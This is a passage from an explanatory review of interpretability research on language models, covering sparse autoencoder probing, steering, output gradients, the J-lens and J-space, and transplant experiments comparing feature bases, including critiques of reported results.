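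Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE classifiers from the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the original activation, with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees or a small neural network. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they picked the best method for each task on validation data, first with SAE classifiers among the options and then without. If SAEs helped, including them should have raised test accuracy.

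With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average gain when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were as uneven as 5% to 95%. The validation data would have been misleading in two other conditions, so the researchers compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE classifier did worse on average when they flipped some of the training labels, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

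SAEs at first looked useful for finding mislabeled data and spurious cues, but simple methods without SAEs matched them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern in which early gains vanished once the researchers found a strong baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope, reached a similar result in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on a different kind of prompt. SAE classifiers did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and related work, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research.

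Marks, who had led the work on sparse feature circuits, objected in the discussion of the post that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which needn't be true. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a perfect decomposition should at least have come close to the probes, and added that the team had also changed its priorities because of failures on other tasks and known defects of SAEs.

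Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept may differ slightly from the dataset's. If so, a feature that captured the model's concept exactly would explain the model better but classify the dataset less accurately. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known concept when good labels are available, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features are the units the model uses.

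Marks sees more promise for SAEs in tasks where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept, as when he and his colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well on that task, which makes the result less impressive.

### Control without explanation

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm a feature's label because it tests an effect instead of a correlation. Steering shows what happens when a direction is added, but not that the model normally relies on that direction, especially at high strengths. Arad and colleagues tried adding up to 100 times the value of the most active feature in their AxBench experiments, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces.

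Even a direction that does well at both detection and steering, as ReFT-r1's do, can still be misleading. The misleading direction in the two-number patching example would pass both tests, because it detects the concept through one number and steers through the other. Copying the whole activation exposes such a direction, but AxBench includes no such test. Its best steering method, prompting, doesn't identify a direction.

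## Output gradients, the J-space and states reused by later questions

An output gradient describes how a very small change would affect one output on one input, whereas steering imposes a large change on the model. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic averaged gradients over many inputs to define the J-space. Another team then compared the J-space with SAE features, principal components and single gradients in one experiment.

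### What averaging adds and removes

In the earlier example, the gradient of the output max(0, h₂ − 1) is 0 at h₂ = 0 and 1 at h₂ = 3. Suppose h₂ is 0 on half of all inputs and 3 on the other half. The average gradient is then ½, which shows that h₂ can influence the output even though the gradient at h₂ = 0 is 0.

Averaging gradients can also hide an influence. If the gradient with respect to another coordinate, h₃, is 5 on half the inputs and −5 on the rest, its average is zero, although h₃ affects the output on every input. Averaging the squared gradients instead gives 25. Sarkar and Deka's causal dimensionality uses squares, so it counts every direction the output is sensitive to. A plain average keeps only directions with a consistent effect, which are easier to label.

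Researchers can also combine the gradients of many outputs on a single input. If pₜ is the probability of token t and gₜ is the gradient of log pₜ, the Fisher matrix is

G = Σₜ pₜ gₜgₜᵀ

For a small change Δh, ½ Δhᵀ G Δh approximates the KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution moves. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested this approximation on 303 ablations of SAE features in Pythia-410M. The approximation's rank correlation with the measured divergence was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation. On a given input, gradients can therefore accurately predict which SAE features will change the output most when ablated.

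### Restoring an SAE's error in two parts

Gradients can also help show what an SAE leaves out. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on Llama 3.2 1B. An ordinary SAE reads a fixed layer. For each token, this one takes the activation h from whichever of layers 3 to 11 has the highest attribution score after normalizing the scores across layers. The score is h · g, where g is the gradient of the log probability of the true next token.

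They split the reconstruction error, r = h − ĥ, into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it:

r_along = (r · g / g · g) g

r_rest = r − r_along

For example, if r = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2), then r_along = (0, 4) and r_rest = (3, 0). They added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured the model's prediction loss.

| Activation used | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
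| Reconstruction only | 3.778 | – |
| Reconstruction plus the part along the gradient | 3.667 | −0.111 |
| Reconstruction plus the rest of the error | 4.108 | +0.330 |

The results changed little when Zeng and colleagues added the logit gradients of the three most likely next tokens to the first part. Restoring this larger first part lowered the loss by 0.128, and restoring the rest raised it by 0.351.

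The average absolute cosine between the error and the gradient was 0.0103, lower than for two random directions, so the part along the gradient accounts for roughly a hundredth of a percent of the error's squared length. Reproducing this part would barely reduce the squared error an SAE is trained to minimize, yet restoring it clearly improves the model's predictions.

Restoring the rest has an even larger effect, although the gradient predicts no effect for a change at right angles to it. That prediction holds only for tiny changes. For example, if the output is h₁ − h₂² and the activation is (1, 0), the gradient is also (1, 0), but raising h₂ to 1 lowers the output by 1. Part of an activation can therefore affect the output even if it is at right angles to the gradient.

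Restoring most of ScopeSAE's error, the part of the activation its reconstruction leaves out, makes the model's predictions worse. This happens because the model already predicted text better with the reconstruction than with the original activation, with a loss about 0.20 lower. That improvement is unusual. When Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE at each layer, all of them raised the loss, by between 0.070 and 0.389. Restoring the whole error would lower the loss for those SAEs, so the result for ScopeSAE is not evidence that SAEs in general leave out only noise.

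The lower loss also doesn't make ScopeSAE a better description of the model, because a description should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. The loss fell by 0.438 on tokens where the model's top guess was right and rose by 0.144 on the others, so the reconstruction seems to make the model more confident in guesses it already favors. It also moved the output distribution much further from the original than an ordinary TopK SAE did, with a KL divergence of 495 compared with 109. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the model's own outputs, the divergence fell to 98 and the improvement in loss disappeared.

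Zeng and colleagues interpret the gain from the part along the gradient as a sign that the SAE loses some useful information. But they also found that the reconstruction's component along the gradient was typically 28% larger than the original's, so the SAE seems to supply too much of it on a typical token. That ratio ignores sign, so the two results may be compatible, but lost information is not the only possible explanation.

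### The J-lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-space in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It starts from a Jacobian, a matrix recording how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes with each coordinate at an earlier layer. As Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe it, the method averages

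∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

over many prompts, over positions t, and over t and all later positions t′. Call the average J. If the model scores token q by taking the dot product of the final activation with u_q, the J-lens vector for q is

v_q = Jᵀu_q

This is an average of output gradients. Suppose two inputs have the Jacobians

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, first row | 1 | 0 |
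| Input 1, second row | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2, first row | 1 | 2 |
| Input 2, second row | 0 | −1 |

A token with u = (1, 0) has the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 2), so its J-lens vector is (1, 1). A token with u = (0, 1) has the gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1), which cancel, so its J-lens vector is zero. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the J-lens vector v_q is the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average, for small changes. This calculation includes the linear parts of the model's final normalization in u_q.

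The J-lens reads an activation by multiplying it by J and applying the model's final output step. The logit lens skips the multiplication, which amounts to assuming that later layers leave the activation unchanged.

There is one J-lens vector for every token in the vocabulary. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, has 151,936 tokens but only 1,536 dimensions in its residual stream, so combining these vectors without restriction could produce any activation. The J-space therefore includes only sums of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights:

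x ≈ Σ_q c_q v_q

where most of the c_q are zero. A procedure called gradient pursuit finds the weights by adding vectors one at a time and adjusting their weights. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe an arbitrary direction by a short list of tokens.

The sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but the dictionary doesn't need labelling afterwards because each J-lens vector comes with a token as its label and, by construction, has an average effect on that token's score. However, a concept with no token of its own has to appear as a combination of tokens, and the method doesn't ensure that a few J-lens vectors reproduce most of an activation.

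According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues split vectors representing concepts into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder, and intervened on each part separately. The best 16 J-lens vectors captured a median of only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance, but this part had a larger effect than the remainder in the task they tested.

This is causal evidence that the model uses something in the J-space. The result is less surprising given that the method chooses directions for their effect on the words the model produces, so a task that requires the model to name a concept favors them. The experiment also doesn't show whether an SAE would have missed the same part of the vector.

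Gurnee and colleagues make a broader claim based on global workspace theory, which explains consciousness in terms of a small shared store that many specialized processes can use. Yan and colleagues list five properties claimed for the J-space: verbal report, directed modulation, internal reasoning, flexible generalization and selectivity. Testing whether several later computations use the same part of an activation would give direct evidence about the broader claim without requiring any conclusion about consciousness.

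### What the J-lens prefers

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_position × ρ_context

Here a is the average size of the response to a small change along v. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the response is across later positions and across contexts.

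Suppose moving along one direction always changes the final activation by (2, 0), while moving along a second changes it by (5, 0) in half of all contexts and by (−5, 0) in the rest. The first direction has a = 2 and both consistencies equal to 1, so the product is 2. The second has a = 5 but a context consistency of 0, so the product is 0. The J-lens ranks the first direction higher, although the second has a stronger effect on every input.

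The topic of a document is likely to have a steady effect on later positions, while the type of the current word is not. The J-lens may therefore miss features that the model uses differently on different prompts. For example, averaging over prompts could dilute the effects of the copying features that Hoang and colleagues found. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. In four open models, the average differed visibly from the individual ones.

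The formula contains no term for the variance of the activations. In the earlier example where the output was 4h₂, the average gradient pointed along h₂, which held 1% of the variance. It would point the same way if h₂ held 99%. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction chosen by the average Jacobian can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. A share of 6% or 7% is therefore no argument for or against the J-space.

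Yan and colleagues offer another interpretation of the average Jacobian. If the activations were normally distributed, it would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the average later final activation from the current one. The two can differ for other distributions. For example, when h₂ is 0 on half of all inputs and 3 on the rest, the average gradient of max(0, h₂ − 1) is ½, but the line through the two outcomes has a slope of ⅔. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normally distributed and include a few extreme values. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the approximation gets worse further from the output, which may explain why the J-lens works poorly in early layers.

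They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a nearby one, where the model is preparing the next token. Others involve positions that influence, or are influenced by, many other positions. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest influence made the lens better at reading out intermediate concepts. The published average may therefore be a rather noisy estimate of the intended directions.

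*JLD* (2026) compared equal numbers of Jacobian-lens and PCA directions in an image model, DINOv2-S. It used directions from an early layer to estimate how different two images look. With 64 directions, the average score over four datasets was 0.905 for the Jacobian lens, 0.851 for PCA and 0.772 for random directions. Using all 384 original coordinates also gave 0.772. The comparison at 64 is somewhat unfavorable to PCA, which did best with 16 directions. Still, directions chosen for their effect on later layers can be more useful than those with the most variance, at least for this purpose.

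### Storing a state before the question

Someone who reads "Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl" might next have to name the tallest person, compare Ann with Carl or reverse the relations. An interpretation based on only one of these questions could miss information that the others need. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, built an experiment around this idea, which they call forked futures. (An API is an interface that lets different programs use the same component.)

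They generated texts describing relations between things, the contents of a computer program's registers, or facts and rules for a proof. They ran the model on each text and saved an activation before choosing a question, so it couldn't contain information about which question would follow. They then continued the same text with many operations, such as querying, comparing, executing or inverting, and recorded the model's next-token probabilities.

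Together, these probability distributions form the activation's future signature. Two program states can both give 3 for a register now but different answers after a later instruction, in which case their signatures differ. Conversely, two differently worded texts that describe the same state should have similar signatures.

Ma and colleagues trained an encoder to compress the activation into a code of 64 numbers and a decoder to recover the information needed for the signature. They compared a single code shared by all operations with separate codes for each operation, a mixture of codes, and a code spread over many components. They preferred the version with the shortest description length, which is the sum of prediction losses on successive blocks of data and a penalty for complexity. The shared code had the lowest score on both Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.292, compared with 1.508 for separate codes)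 and Llama 3 8B (1.187, compared with 1.481). All four versions preserved the signatures almost equally well, so the main argument for a shared code is its shorter description length.

A code can be short without the language model using it. To test causally whether the model uses the code, Ma and colleagues took the code from one text, the donor, and inserted it while the model processed another, the base, leaving the rest of the base activation unchanged. This is an interchange intervention on a learned code. Unlike DAS, it doesn't require anyone to name the variable in advance.

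The result's composite score is the average of three measures. Target correctness is how often the model gives the answer that the donor's state implies. Locality is how often unrelated facts from the base stay unchanged. Copy preservation is one minus the rate at which the model copies irrelevant details from the donor, such as names. If 80% of answers are correct, 90% of unrelated facts stay unchanged and 10% of outputs copy irrelevant details, the composite is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.87.

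They also blocked the paths through which the code seemed to reach later layers. Blocking paths that matched the learned code removed an average of 74.9% of a transplant's effect, compared with 15.0% for control paths at similar distances. This supports the claim that the model uses the code, which a successful transplant alone would not establish.

### Comparing the bases

Ma and colleagues compared the learned code with other bases at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The transplantation scores are approximate because they were read from a plot. "Unwanted changes" is the error rate on things the intervention should have left alone. In the third row, Ma and colleagues label the error rate as an SAE's but the transplantation score as "SAE/Transcoder".

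| Basis | Transplantation score | Unwanted changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 82 | – |
| Learned code | 80 | 4 |
| SAE or transcoder features | 62 | 11–12 |
| Output gradient | 54 | 15 |
| PCA | Below the top two | 19 |
| Random directions | 41 | 27–28 |

Their explanation for the output gradient is that it follows the current output, which makes sense. If the current answer depends on h₁ and a later question depends on h₂, the gradient of the current answer is along h₁, so a transplant along that gradient does not transfer h₂. The J-lens averages effects on both current and later positions, so it is more likely to include h₂.

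PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, which may reflect the wording or subject of the text. Moving the largest components from donor to base would then transfer some of that wording or subject too, which is consistent with the high rate of unwanted changes. Ma and colleagues say PCA remains at a disadvantage even when the number of directions and their sparsity are matched.

They give less explanation of why SAE or transcoder features fall short, beyond describing them as a sparse representation. These dictionaries may split the required state into many features, as they do with weekdays and the order of names. The state may also lie partly in the reconstruction error, which selected features can't transfer. The comparison doesn't separate these two plausible causes.

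Ma and colleagues trained the learned code on the same kinds of texts and operations that they used in the tests, though they held out some operations. This gives the code an advantage similar to that of DAS. J-lens vectors need no such training, so if the J-space really matches the learned code, its result is more impressive.

### How far to trust the ranking

The paper is a preprint, and the ranking comes from one layer of one small model. The scores in the table are hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues don't define them alongside the comparison. They may not be the composite described above, since the learned code scored 0.87 on that composite but 0.80 in the table.

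The composite has a serious weakness. If the donor and base imply different answers, an intervention that does nothing gets 0 for target correctness but 1 for both locality and copy preservation, so its composite is about 0.67. Ma and colleagues report 0.64 for the mixture of codes and 0.46 for the distributed code, so by this measure both are worse than leaving the model alone. The separate components are much more informative, since the shared code has a target correctness of 0.91, which an intervention that does nothing couldn't achieve.

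Some of the reported results are inconsistent. The distributed code's three components are 0.48, 0.52 and 0.42, which average 0.473, not the reported 0.46. Ma and colleagues attribute small discrepancies to rounding, but rounding the components could lower the true average only to about 0.468. They also say in one place that transplants between different kinds of task are close to random, although the shared code's composite is 0.78 for these transplants and 0.53 for random donors.

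The claimed tie between the J-space and the learned code also has a statistical problem. Ma and colleagues used an equivalence test, in which a significant result supports the claim that the difference falls within a chosen margin. They describe the comparison as both equivalent and non-significant, so it isn't clear that the test established a tie. The supplement also contains unfinished instructions, such as a reminder to replace shortened file checksums before release.

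A separate check applied the method for finding a shared code to small transformers with known structures. The method identified 14 of 16 structures correctly. It wrongly found a shared code in one of the 12 models that had none, a false-positive rate of 8.3% against a target of less than 5%. The check did not test the ranking of feature bases.

The ranking is weakest as evidence about SAEs and transcoders, because Ma and colleagues give the two a combined score and don't identify the dictionaries when they describe the comparison. Readers can't tell whether the features came from an SAE on the residual stream or a transcoder for an MLP layer, how many features were active, or how large the reconstruction error was. In the GPT-2 test on countries and continents, the choice of SAE alone could make a larger difference than the 20-point gap in this ranking between the J-space and the combined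 SAE and transcoder score.
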